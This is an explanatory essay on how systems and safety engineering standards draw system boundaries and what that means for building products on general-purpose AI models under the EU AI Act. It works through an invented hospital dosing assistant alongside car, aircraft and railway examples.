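# How systems and safety engineering define a system and its boundary, and what carries over to general-purpose AI models

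## What is a system boundary, and what depends on it?

In engineering, a system is a set of parts that work together for some purpose. A car is a system, and so is an air traffic control centre with its radars, radios and staff. Engineers call a part an element when they can give it its own requirements, which state what it must do and how well. The system boundary separates the system under study from everything else. The environment is everything outside the boundary that affects the system or is affected by it. An interface is a point where something, such as a signal, a command, a form or energy, passes between two elements or crosses the system boundary. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 formally defines several of these terms.

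A system boundary need not follow any physical edge. The Open University's *System boundaries*, a short teaching text, describes the boundary as "a conceptual line" and gives the example of a hospital that owns a set of patient monitors and a separate database of medical records. The hospital can connect the two into one larger system without moving anything on the wards. If a monitor then detects a heart problem in a patient who is taking a common drug, the software can check the patient's record for an allergy that might explain it, which neither system could do before.

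Where a system's boundary goes depends on what the people drawing it want to do. *Engineered System Context*, an article by Adcock, Wells and colleagues in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), bases the choice on what the engineers can change and what they must take as fixed. Different boundaries can therefore be right for different people. A team that designs the control computer of a car engine can treat the engine as part of the system's surroundings. For the car maker, the engine is part of the system, and for someone planning a transport service, so are the whole car and its driver. In their handbook on STPA, a method of hazard analysis, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas similarly recommend drawing the boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary* reproduces that passage, but also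 calls the boundary "an arbitrary construct" that may mark only a division of responsibility between two teams.

Calling a boundary "arbitrary" is a little strong. Nobody can find a machine's boundary just by looking at it, but a boundary can still be a bad one for the job. Drawing it around what the designer controls is practical, since a designer can't redesign somebody else's product, but people are often hurt by things outside the designer's control. Adcock and colleagues acknowledge this by keeping a wider system alongside the one under the engineer's direct control. The wider system includes every element needed to understand how the whole behaves.

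### What the choice settles

Safety work begins by defining which harms count. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) covers death, physical or psychological injury and damage to people's health. It includes environmental damage or an unreliable weapon only where a risk to life results. Leveson and Thomas allow a broader range of harms, including property damage, pollution, mission failure and loss of reputation. A hazard is roughly a state or condition that can lead to harm, although the exact definition varies between standards.

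A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this standard definition and traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Before they can make the argument, someone has to specify the system and its operating environment.

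Suppose a safety team draws its boundary around the monitors alone. It will look for missed alarms, false alarms and flat batteries. It has no reason to look for an allergy filed under the wrong patient's name, because allergy records are outside its system. If the boundary also includes the medical records database, the misfiled allergy is a hazard the team has to deal with.

The evidence needed also changes with the boundary. Bench tests of a monitor's sensors are good evidence about the monitor, but they don't show that the software fetches the right record. According to the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework, software alone does not typically lead to losses, because it has to run somewhere, and where it runs determines which losses are possible. Tests of any program in isolation can therefore be only part of the evidence that people are safe.

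The boundary also determines who has to act. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the scope of the contract, meaning what the contractor must deliver and analyse, sets the boundary of the contractor's safety work. The parties negotiate this scope early in the project. A contractor may be responsible only for what its equipment contributes to the risk to life, or for the full risk of operating it. The people who later use the equipment reassess safety in their own circumstances, and may write a separate operating safety case where those circumstances differ from what the original case covered. If one party's contract leaves out a risk, another party has to take responsibility for it and know that they have done so.

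The boundary also affects which changes reopen the analysis. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case lasts from the start of development until the system goes out of service, so its owners need a way to tell when it is out of date. A new version of the record-matching software is a change inside the boundary, and the team that installs it will know about it. But if the ward starts admitting children, whose normal heart rates differ from those of adults, the change is in the environment. The team will react only if it wrote down "adult patients" as an assumption and someone checks that it still holds.

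### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many kinds of task and that other organisations build into products its developer did not design. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. In the narrow sense, a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, adjusted during training, together with a specification of how to compute with them. It does nothing on its own, so another program has to give it text and use the text it returns.

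The EU's AI Act relies on the same separation because it places different duties on firms that make models and firms that make products from them. The clearest statement is in one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu). It says that models are "essential components" of AI systems but need further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become systems. A firm can supply a model as a download, for instance, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

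The EU AI Act sets the legally binding definitions, which are reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. A downstream provider provides an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*.

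Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model but does not define an AI model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and standards and found that models are defined less often elsewhere too, with 43 definitions against 83 for AI systems and related terms. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture. The system is one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

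This settles most cases. The system prompt, standing instructions that a developer sends to the model with each request, is outside the model, and so is a database from which the software retrieves documents. A small set of extra trained parameters that someone attaches to adapt the model to a task is inside. Filters, which screen inputs or outputs, are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues first allow that a filter with trained parameters may count as part of a model, but later class output filters as system components without that qualification.

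This matters in practice because firms often sell a bundle of components as a "model". Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, its public description of the model, also covers product-level safety filtering. OpenAI called its document for GPT-3 a model card and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Sun and colleagues do not object to firms setting their own boundaries in contracts, as long as an identifiable party is responsible for each obligation.

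In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers had used another company's language model and argued that the model could produce explicit text anyway. The court focused instead on what they had built around the model: altered system prompts, weakened safety constraints, and a design that drew users into explicit exchanges. The case shows that a component's capability and a product's behaviour can be separate questions, with different people responsible for each, though one obscenity conviction is thin evidence of how courts elsewhere would apportion blame for an injury.

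### The dosing assistant

The dosing assistant is an invented example. Hospital doctors and other prescribers use it to draft medication orders. The hospital's software team built it on a general-purpose model that an outside company runs.

A clinician opens a patient's file in the electronic prescribing system and asks for a draft order, say for an antibiotic after surgery. The hospital's software collects the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and current medicines. It adds the relevant entry from a drug database and the hospital's standing instructions for the model, such as the order format and units to use. The software sends all of this over a network to the model provider's computers. The model returns a draft order with a drug, dose, route and frequency. An automatic dose checker, a conventional program with fixed limits for each drug, then blocks the draft if the dose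 exceeds the maximum for a patient of that age and weight. If the draft passes, it appears in the prescribing system, where the clinician approves, edits or rejects it. A nurse gives the medicine to the patient.

The provider can update the model. The hospital cannot, and it may learn of an update only when the drafts start to look different.

Under the Act, the outside company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The hospital is a downstream provider, because it integrates that model into a system and puts it into service under its own name, and it is also the deployer. The assistant as a whole is probably not a general-purpose system. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 100 Further cases of AI models with a general-purpose*, a system is general-purpose when the model inside it gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes, and this one is for drafting medication orders.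 If it had a free-text box where staff could ask the model anything, that classification would be in doubt.

The dose checker has its own status under the Act, which uses the category of "safety component" to help decide which AI systems are high-risk. The July 2026 amendment tightened that category. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. The checker meets this test because it exists to stop overdoses, while the model fails it because its purpose is to save the clinician time. However, the definition still covers any component whose failure endangers health, and a wrong draft can do that, so on a straightforward reading the model may also be a safety component.

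### Three boundaries for one tool

The narrowest possible boundary contains only the model. A safety claim about it would cover only the text that the model returns for stated kinds of input. The provider can support such a claim with tests on thousands of medical questions. But harm to patients occurs outside this boundary, when someone gives a wrong dose that appeared in a draft. The provider also knows nothing about the hospital's database or wards. And the hospital can change every draft by rewriting its standing instructions to the model, without altering anything that the provider analysed.

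A wider boundary encloses the model and the hospital software around it: the instructions, the drug database, the dose checker and the prescribing system. A safety claim about this system would cover the orders that reach the clinician's screen, given what the hospital has on record about the patient. This system also has new hazards. The prescribing system might hold a weight in pounds where the instructions call for kilograms, or the checker might have no limit for a drug that came on the market last month. In both cases, the model could perform exactly as it did in its provider's tests.

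This boundary conflicts with the advice to enclose what one controls, because someone else controls the most important element. It also means that when the provider updates the model, the hospital's system changes, whether or not anyone tells the hospital. If the assistant counts as high-risk, the Act's test of a "substantial modification" applies. The European Commission's text defines this as a change that the initial conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements) did not foresee or plan for, and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. Whether a model update reopens the assessment therefore depends partly on how far the hospital had planned for updates.

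The widest candidate boundary adds the clinician and the ward's procedures. SEBoK's *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals* calls such a mixture of people and technology socio-technical. A safety claim at this level would cover the medicine that patients actually receive. The patient is outside all three boundaries. The system affects the patient, whose weight, kidneys and allergies also affect the system.

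The biggest difference between the software boundary and the ward boundary is whether the clinician is part of the system or its environment. If she is part of the environment, the hospital can write down "a clinician reviews every draft" as an assumption and rely on it. If she is part of the system, the hospital has to show how often she catches a wrong dose at the end of a night shift, after forty correct drafts. That evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and a new staffing rota could make it obsolete. The provider could not collect it at all. Its claim about the model may be sound, but a ward manager who mistakes it for a claim about patients will still have no evidence that the review works.

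## How does systems engineering separate a system from its environment?

Several of the terms above come from *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023), an international standard that engineers call 15288 because related standards share its title. It covers the whole life of a system, from the first idea to disposal. This affects how it treats boundaries, because what a system interacts with changes over time. An aircraft, for example, spends its first months in a factory and the next thirty years at airports.

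The system of interest is the system whose life cycle the engineers are considering. Under the standard, its parts, called system elements, can be hardware, software, data, people, processes, procedures, services, facilities, materials or naturally occurring things such as water. An element therefore doesn't have to be a physical object or something the project built.

The standard names three kinds of system that relate to the system of interest. An enabling system supports the system of interest at some stage of its life but "does not necessarily contribute directly to its function during operation". An interoperating system exchanges information with the system of interest and uses that information. The third kind, an interfacing system, has no entry in the list of definitions, but the term presumably means any system that shares an interface with the system of interest.

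In 15288, the environment is the "context determining the setting and circumstances of all influences upon a system". This definition is narrower than that of the operating environment in safety work, which also includes whatever the system affects.

### An aircraft and its neighbours

If an airliner is the system of interest, its elements include the wings, the engines, and the flight-control computers with their software. The factory that builds it and the simulator in which its pilots train are enabling systems. Air traffic control is an interoperating system because the aircraft reports its position, controllers use the reports to keep traffic apart, and the crew act on the controllers' instructions. The airport is an interfacing system because its runway supports the aircraft and its trucks supply fuel. The operating environment also includes things nobody designed, such as wind, ice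 and birds.

Enabling systems are easy to leave out of a safety analysis because they are absent when accidents happen. If a flight simulator recovers from a stall more readily than the real aircraft does, pilots will learn the wrong response, and they may use it years later in an aircraft that has no fault.

Engineers have to decide whether the pilots are inside the system boundary, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 allows either choice. A note to its definition of an operator allows a person, together with their knowledge, skills and procedures, to count as an element of the system. Another note distinguishes performing operations on a system from performing operations of a system, based on whether the operating instructions lie inside the boundary.

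### Recursion

Any element can become someone else's system of interest, as the engine's control computer did in the earlier car example. The standard calls this recursion, which means applying the same processes again at successive levels of the system's structure. (Iteration means repeating them at the same level.) Engineers can also treat an enabling system as a system of interest, as the simulator's manufacturer does when it considers the simulator's requirements, its elements and the factory that builds it.

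*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-2, 2024), a guide to applying the standard, adds that each element has its own life cycle and enabling systems. The aircraft maker therefore depends on its engine supplier's test rigs, and perhaps on those of companies two or three steps further down the supply chain.

The guide distinguishes a project's span of interest from its span of control. The span of interest includes the system of interest and its related enabling systems. The span of control includes the system of interest and only those enabling systems that the project directs. If an aircraft maker runs its own assembly line but buys time in another organization's wind tunnel, both are in its span of interest, but only the assembly line is in its span of control. The definition assumes that the project controls the whole system of interest, which will be a problem for the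 dosing assistant.

### When engineers fix the boundary

According to the guide, engineers should start by defining the system's purpose, its stakeholders (everyone with an interest in it), and its boundaries, "including human interactions". They do this through a process called business or mission analysis, which examines the problem or opportunity that prompted the project. They then use the results to establish what the stakeholders need, and only after that do they write requirements for the system as a whole.

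At that point the engineers still don't know what the parts will be. They settle the structure in two later processes, architecture definition and design definition. If later work shows a problem, they can revise earlier decisions, including the boundary, but the intended order is purpose, then boundary, then parts.

A hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model and then looks for a use for it reverses this sequence. It has chosen the most important part of the system before asking why wrong medication orders get written. If most of them come from out-of-date body weights in patients' files, a boundary drawn around the software that drafts orders will leave out the main cause.

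The 2023 edition of 15288 replaced the 2015 edition. It changed the explanations more than the method, and none of the changes would make an engineer redraw an existing boundary. According to the guide, the life-cycle processes are the same, except that some, including business or mission analysis, were improved and architecture definition was renamed. The new edition explains iteration and recursion more fully and moves the material on systems of systems from an annex into the main text. The 2015 edition defined a system as a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". The 2023 definition starts instead from an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour or meaning that the separate parts lack.

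### Systems of systems

Recursion works well when one organisation has authority over the whole system. An aircraft maker can set requirements for its engine supplier, which can then set requirements for the maker of the fuel pump. Nobody has that authority over air transport as a whole. Airlines, airports and air traffic control organisations own their systems separately and run them for their own purposes, but passengers reach their destinations only because those systems work together.

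Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems, and its members constituent systems. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, *Systems and software engineering* (2019), is for engineers whose own system will be a constituent. It uses two tests that the systems engineer Mark Maier proposed in 1998. Constituents must be operationally independent, meaning each can do something useful alone, and managerially independent, meaning each is likely to have its own managers, who may have different goals. A system must pass both tests to count as a system of systems, however large or scattered it is. An airliner's engines fail both, because an engine is useful only for powering an aircraft and the aircraft maker decides how it fits.

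ISO/IEC/IEEE 21840, *Systems and software engineering* (2019), is the companion standard for people who work on a whole system of systems. It says that nobody can recognise a system of systems from a diagram of its parts, because the difference lies in how the parts behave and who manages them. According to the standard, an ordinary system tends to have a static boundary, clear accountability and one life cycle, while a system of systems tends to have a changing boundary, several owners, no clear accountability, and parts that change at different times. Some owners may not know that their system is part of one.

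The missing accountability is the most serious of these for safety. The owner of an ordinary system who finds a dangerous interaction between two parts can order a change to either, but in a system of systems, the person who finds it may have to persuade another organisation to spend money on a problem that doesn't affect its own customers. SEBoK's article *Systems of Systems (SoS)* lists authority among the field's main difficulties. It also describes the constituents as doing most of the development and verification, while the engineers responsible for the whole monitor and review the work.

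### A proposal to put everything in exactly one class

SureshKumar and Kannan (2026) argue in *A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model in Systems Engineering* that engineers treat boundaries too casually. They describe a fault in which people count something as part of the system when claiming credit for a good result, then treat it as outside when asked for evidence or who caused a failure.

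A hospital could easily shift the system boundary this way with the dosing assistant. In a funding request, it could count the clinician as part of the system and report that very few wrong orders get through, a figure that depends on clinicians catching the bad drafts. After an accident, it could treat the clinician as outside the system, pointing out that the assistant only writes drafts and the clinician makes the decision.

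SureshKumar and Kannan's remedy is to define a boundary as a partition. Let U be the set of all entities in the engineers' description of the situation. The boundary divides U into an internal set, U_int, and an external set, U_ext, such that

U_int ∩ U_ext = ∅ and U_int ∪ U_ext = U.

Every entity is either inside the system or outside it. Those outside are either external systems, which exchange things with the system, or part of the operational environment, which acts on it. Each entity therefore belongs to exactly one of three classes, and it stays there as long as the engineers keep the same boundary.

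The partition also sorts interactions. In the theory, an interaction is an ordered pair (x, y), meaning that something can flow from x to y. It is internal if both x and y are inside the system, external if both are outside, and inbound or outbound if it crosses the boundary. The flow passes only if y has a function that accepts it. This condition is written o(x, y) ∈ Dom(f_y), where o(x, y) is the output sent from x to y and Dom(f_y) is the set of inputs that y's function can take.

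This condition is a useful but limited safeguard. A draft order with the dose written as "some" would fail it because the prescribing system needs a number, but a draft for twice the right dose would pass because the number is in the correct field and format.

Engineers can still move the boundary, as long as they declare the move. SureshKumar and Kannan prove that the same rules apply when someone draws a new boundary around one of the parts (formally, recursion). They also prove that moving the boundary can change whether an outcome counts as internal or external, but not whether it occurred. For example, if a nurse gave the wrong dose, that remains true whichever boundary the investigators choose.

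The definitions contain a gap that matters for safety. An outbound interaction must end at an external system, while the environment appears only as a source of influences. A flow from the system into the environment, such as a chemical leaking into a river, therefore fits none of the four kinds of interaction, although the theory presents them as covering every case. A later definition of external outcomes does allow such flows. Engineers can avoid the inconsistency by classing everything the system might harm as an external system, as the paper's traffic-light example does with pedestrians.

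There is little evidence that the method helps. SureshKumar and Kannan call boundary ambiguity one of the most common sources of reasoning failure in systems engineering, but they offer no survey or accident record to show how common it is. They illustrate the theory with the traffic light and a scripted conversation about an unnamed "System A". They also acknowledge that it doesn't yet handle uncertainty or behaviour that changes over time, and that its conclusions depend on the quality of the engineers' list of entities and interactions. The proofs show what follows from the definitions, but it is still unknown whether teams that use those definitions make fewer mistakes.

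### Is strict partition practicable?

Engineers can decide whether each thing is inside or outside the system as long as they specify the system of interest and the date. Two organisations may legitimately give different answers about the same part because they have different systems of interest. Either one makes an error only if it changes its answer partway through an argument.

Some things are hard to place inside or outside a system because they do more than one job. For example, a model provider's data centre may both answer customers' requests and train the next model. This can be resolved by classifying the data centre's functions rather than the building. SureshKumar and Kannan's theory suits this approach because it treats a system's internal entities as functions.

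Mutually exclusive classes work less well for neighbouring systems, because the categories in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 overlap by definition. An airline's maintenance computer supports the aircraft between flights, so it is an enabling system. If it also receives engine readings from the aircraft and uses them to schedule repairs, it is an interoperating system too. Putting it in only one class would leave out either the support or the data exchange, and both can go wrong.

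SureshKumar and Kannan have no class for enabling systems. An aircraft factory exchanges nothing with an aircraft in flight, so it doesn't fit their description of an external system, and it is hardly part of the operational environment either. An analyst might therefore leave it out as irrelevant. By contrast, SEBoK's *System-of-Interest (glossary)* (2025) allows a system of interest to include enabling systems. A workable compromise is to classify each item as either inside or outside the system, then attach as many of the other labels as apply.

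### Classifying the parts of the dosing assistant

The table applies this compromise to the dosing assistant. The boundary includes the model and the hospital software around it, but not the people. Two of the entries, the laboratory's computer and the hospital's test copy, are things a real hospital would probably have.

| Part | Side | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, dose checker, software that gathers the patient's details | Inside | Elements that the hospital controls |
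| Drug database | Inside | Element consisting of data |
| Electronic prescribing system | Inside | Element that the hospital also uses without the assistant |
| Remotely hosted model | Inside | Element that the provider supplies as a service |
| Laboratory computer that receives test requests and returns kidney results | Outside | Interoperating system |
| Hospital's test copy of the assistant | Outside | Enabling system |
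| Provider's training and evaluation facilities | Outside | Enabling systems for the model |
| Clinician | Outside | Operator, and part of the operating environment |
| Nurse and patient | Outside | Part of the operating environment |

The hosted model is the most debatable entry. It exchanges information with the hospital's software and uses what it receives, which matches 15288's definition of an interoperating system. It also belongs to another company and serves thousands of other customers. But the standard lists services as possible elements, and a service by definition requires the supplier to do something for the customer. The provider's computers do that each time they process a request.

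The assistant's purpose should decide whether the model is inside the system boundary. That purpose is to draft medication orders, and the model writes the drafts. Without the model, the system is a program that sends a patient's details to another company and checks the reply. A hospital could analyse that smaller system, but it would have to assume that the reply might contain any order, and show that the dose checker would stop every dangerous one. The checker in the example can't do this because its limits depend only on age and weight. It would pass a dose that is normal for most adults but harmful to someone with failing kidneys. If the hospital wants to rely on the model to write good drafts, it has to include the model in the system and find evidence about it.

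If the hospital puts the model inside the boundary, it again has the problem that the provider can change the model and the hospital can't. Engineers usually control an element by setting a baseline, which 15288 defines as a formally approved version fixed at a specific time, but the hospital can't hold the model to a baseline unless the provider agrees. The guide's span of control covers the whole system of interest, so it no longer describes the hospital's position. A partition records only which side of the boundary each part is on, so the hospital also needs to record who can change each part.

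By Maier's tests, the model also looks like a constituent of a system of systems. It does useful work without the hospital, and its managers have their own goals. Some constituents are included without their managers' knowledge, and the model may be one of them, since its provider may not know that it is drafting antibiotic orders. The rest of the assistant is an ordinary system, with one owner and a clear purpose. Calling the whole assistant a system of systems would therefore be an exaggeration, and might suggest that nobody is accountable for it when the hospital plainly is. But the hospital should expect the difficulties that 21840 describes wherever the model is involved, especially changes made on the provider's schedule.

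### Are training and evaluation facilities enabling systems?

The provider's training facility fits the definition of an enabling system well, because it produced the model but plays no part when a clinician asks for a draft. The evaluation facility, where the provider tests each new version, also fits. Strictly, both enable the model rather than the dosing assistant, just as an engine supplier's test rig enables the engine. They still fall within the hospital's span of interest, because a mistake in either can affect a patient. For instance, if the training data included many old dosing guidelines, the model may draft doses that doctors have since abandoned. The hospital can't inspect the training facility, so it would have to find the problem in the drafts.

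If the provider collects clinicians' corrections and trains the next model on them, the training facility becomes an interoperating system as well as an enabling one, because it now receives and uses information from the assistant. If clinicians on one ward habitually make the same mistaken correction, the next model may learn it and repeat it on every ward. A hospital that had classified the training facility only as an enabling system would have no reason to look for this new hazard.

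Evaluation can also fall on either side of the boundary. Tests before release are enabling work, but a filter that screens each draft as the model produces it takes part in operation, so it belongs inside the boundary with the model. This holds even if the same team at the provider built the tests and the filter.

### What ISO/IEC 5338 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, adapts the life-cycle processes of 15288 and its software counterpart, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, to AI systems. It keeps many of them unchanged, modifies others, and adds three specific to AI. Knowledge acquisition gathers what people already know about the problem, AI data engineering prepares the data the model needs, and continuous validation checks that the model still performs acceptably after it goes into use.

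For the dosing assistant, different organisations would carry out these processes. Hospital pharmacists have much of the knowledge about dosing, while the provider prepares the training data, probably without a hospital in mind. Of these processes, continuous validation most directly helps the hospital deal with a model it can't keep at a fixed version. The hospital could keep a few hundred past cases for which pharmacists have agreed the right order, send them to the model every night, and compare the new drafts with the agreed orders. A sudden rise in disagreements would suggest that the provider had changed something, perhaps before any clinician noticed. The hospital would still need to agree in advance how many disagreements are enough to switch the assistant off.

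## What must be defined before hazard analysis begins?

Besides knowing which parts are inside the system and which are outside, hazard analysts need to know what the system is supposed to do, where people will use it, and what its designers have assumed. The car and railway industries both require engineers to write this down before they start looking for hazards.

### Defining a vehicle function

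ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which means preventing harm when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. It uses the term "item" for the system or combination of systems under analysis that carries out a vehicle function. In Part 3 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), the item definition is in clause 5, before the hazard analysis and risk assessment in clause 6. In clause 7, engineers use the results to develop a functional safety concept, which sets out how the item will avoid or control the hazards they found.

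Clause 5 requires engineers to describe what the item does at the level of the whole vehicle, its operating modes, the laws and standards that apply, and the environment it will work in. They record known failures and hazards, often from earlier products. They also draw the item's boundary, list the elements inside it, and state what the item requires from other items and what they require from it. The table gives a shortened, invented definition for automatic emergency braking.

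| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Brake the car when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted |
| Operating modes | Off, standby, warning, braking, fault |
| Boundary | Radar, camera and control unit inside; brakes outside |
| Interfaces | Speed and pedal position in; braking requests out to the brake controller |
| Effects on other items | Cruise control must give way; brake lights must come on |
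| Operating environment | Public roads, day and night, with a driver at the wheel |
| Known hazards | Hard braking when nothing is in the way |

Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, advises that by the end of this step the key designers and managers should be able to picture the item as if it already existed. That is more detail than ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 requires at this stage, since that standard defines the parts only after the requirements. The early detail suits carmakers because they have usually built something similar before.

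The hazard analysis works through the functions in the definition and asks how each could go wrong. Emergency braking might fail to happen, happen for no reason, or come too late. The engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often vehicles are in that situation. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which, as ISO explains, determines which of the standard's requirements apply. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer:

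S + E + C = 7 → ASIL A; 8 → B; 9 → C; 10 → D.

Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Each scale also has a zero class, and an event rated zero on any scale needs no ASIL.

Suppose a malfunction makes the car brake hard on a clear motorway with traffic close behind. Someone could die (S3), cars are often in that situation (E4), and the driver behind has almost no time to react (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives level D without anyone having to estimate how likely the malfunction is.

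The item definition affects these ratings. Here it includes a driver, who can often still brake if emergency braking fails to act. In a driverless car with the same radar and software, that failure would get the worst controllability rating.

Where engineers draw the boundary can matter just as much, because they rate the item as if its own safety mechanisms did not exist but may take account of a measure outside the item if it is sufficiently independent. A limit on braking force can therefore lower the rating if it belongs to the separate brake controller, but not if it belongs to the emergency braking software. This rule stops a team from relying on a safeguard before setting any requirements for it. It also gives the team a reason to place the safeguard outside the item, where someone else must make sure it works.

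Part 3 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning systems and, in ISO's words, "does not address the nominal performance" of those systems. If every part works as designed but the camera still fails to recognise a pedestrian in a rain cape, carmakers use ISO 21448, a separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, retitles Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The new title suggests that Part 3 will still centre on the item, though the wording of clause 5 may change. A 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, which covers hardware, is due to begin on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026). The British Standards Institution plans to open Parts 7, 8 and 9 to public comment the same day, according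 to its *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put publication in 2027 at the earliest.

### Defining a change to a railway

The European railway standard EN 50126-1:2017 divides a system's life into 12 phases. In the second, "system definition and operational context", engineers set out what the system is for, where its boundary lies, and how the railway will operate and maintain it. Risk analysis follows in the third phase.

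EU law requires a similar step for railways. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013, August 2015 version), anyone proposing a technical, operational or organisational change to a railway must start by defining the system under assessment. The proposer might be a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer.

A train operator might want drivers to close the doors themselves, using cameras, instead of relying on a guard. The regulation lists seven things that the system definition must cover. The purpose is to let passengers on and off and keep the train from leaving with a door open. The functions and elements include the doors, the cameras and the driver, because human elements count where they are relevant. To define the boundary, the operator must identify the systems that interact with the doors, such as the motors that move the train. The interfaces include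 a signal that every door is shut. The environment includes vibration, electromagnetic interference and the way people use the doors. The operator must also list existing safety measures, such as a rubber edge that detects a trapped hand. Finally, the operator must state the assumptions that limit the risk assessment. One might be that the cameras show every door at every platform on the route.

The railway definition lists existing safety measures, so the proposer takes the rubber edge into account when estimating a risk. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker would ignore the edge if it were part of the item. Once the risk assessment has produced safety requirements, the railway proposer adds them to the definition and, where necessary, repeats the process. It ends when the system meets all the requirements and no further reasonably foreseeable hazards need considering.

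The University of York's *Defining system scope*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, warns that a narrow definition reduces the work but leaves anything outside it unexamined. The railway regulation closes part of this gap by requiring the proposer, however it defines the system, to also manage the risks of integrating that system into the railway as a whole. An operator that defined its system as "cameras and screens" would still have to ask whether drivers can watch eight pictures while a signal ahead changes.

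### When a change reopens the assessment

Suppose the operator sends its trains to a station with a curved platform, where the cameras can't see the last door. The equipment is the same, but an assumption in the definition is now false.

Under the European Commission's regulation, a change with no effect on safety doesn't require the risk management process. If there is an effect, and no national rule settles the matter, the proposer judges whether the change is significant, using six criteria:

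- how bad a credible worst-case failure would be, given any safety barriers outside the system
- how new the change is, both to the railway sector and to the organisation making it
- how complex it is
- whether the proposer can monitor it throughout the system's life and step in
- whether the proposer can go back to the previous system
- how much it adds to other recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant

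A significant change triggers the whole process, starting with a new system definition. For any other change, the proposer only has to document why it decided the change wasn't significant. Another railway can rely on an earlier assessment only after showing that equivalent criteria for acceptable risk applied and that it will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. For example, it can't rely on an assessment made for straight platforms if its own platforms are curved.

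ISO 26262 contains a less detailed version of the same idea. Engineers analyse the impact of a change to an item or its environment, then decide which earlier safety work to repeat.

The six criteria apply well to the dosing assistant. When the provider updates the model, the hospital can't reverse the change and may not notice it, so the update does badly on monitoring and reversibility. The last criterion may be the most useful, because a provider could make a dozen small updates in a year that each seem too minor for a new assessment but together make the drafts quite unlike those the hospital originally assessed.

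### Stating the environment for a car with no driver

Designers can describe the environment of an emergency braking system as "public roads, day and night" because a driver decides whether to set out in a snowstorm. A driverless car has no driver to make that decision, so its designers have to state the environment much more exactly. They define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the automated driving system is designed to operate. It might cover motorways in one region, in daylight, at up to 100 km/h, with no snow on the road.

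An ODD consists of attributes, such as rainfall or road type, and the values that each may take. These values can depend on one another. For example, a car that is safe at 100 km/h in dry weather may be safe only up to 60 km/h in heavy rain. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposes wording for UN rules under which a manufacturer's safety case would cover dependencies between values as well as between attributes.

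A vehicle detects that it has left its operational design domain by comparing what it can measure with the stated limits. It uses satellite positioning and a map to check whether it is on a permitted road, and cameras and a rain sensor to estimate the weather. It can also monitor its own sensors. If fog cuts the distance at which they reliably detect objects, the vehicle can treat that as a limit without identifying the fog. When it gets close to a limit, it asks the driver to take over, if there is one, or slows down and stops somewhere safe. It has to begin early because it can't immediately get out of conditions such as a snowstorm.

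This works only for conditions that the designers listed and the car can measure. The car can detect black ice from wheel slip, but only once it is already on the ice. If nobody thought of a carnival procession, the car may keep driving as if it were still within its ODD, unless the procession also affects something the car measures.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in 2024, applies the same approach to AI components in cars. According to a trade blog post, *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026), teams must document the ODD of an AI element and show that the vehicle enforces the ODD's limits while driving. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. BSI lists a two-part standard on the subject only as a proposal.

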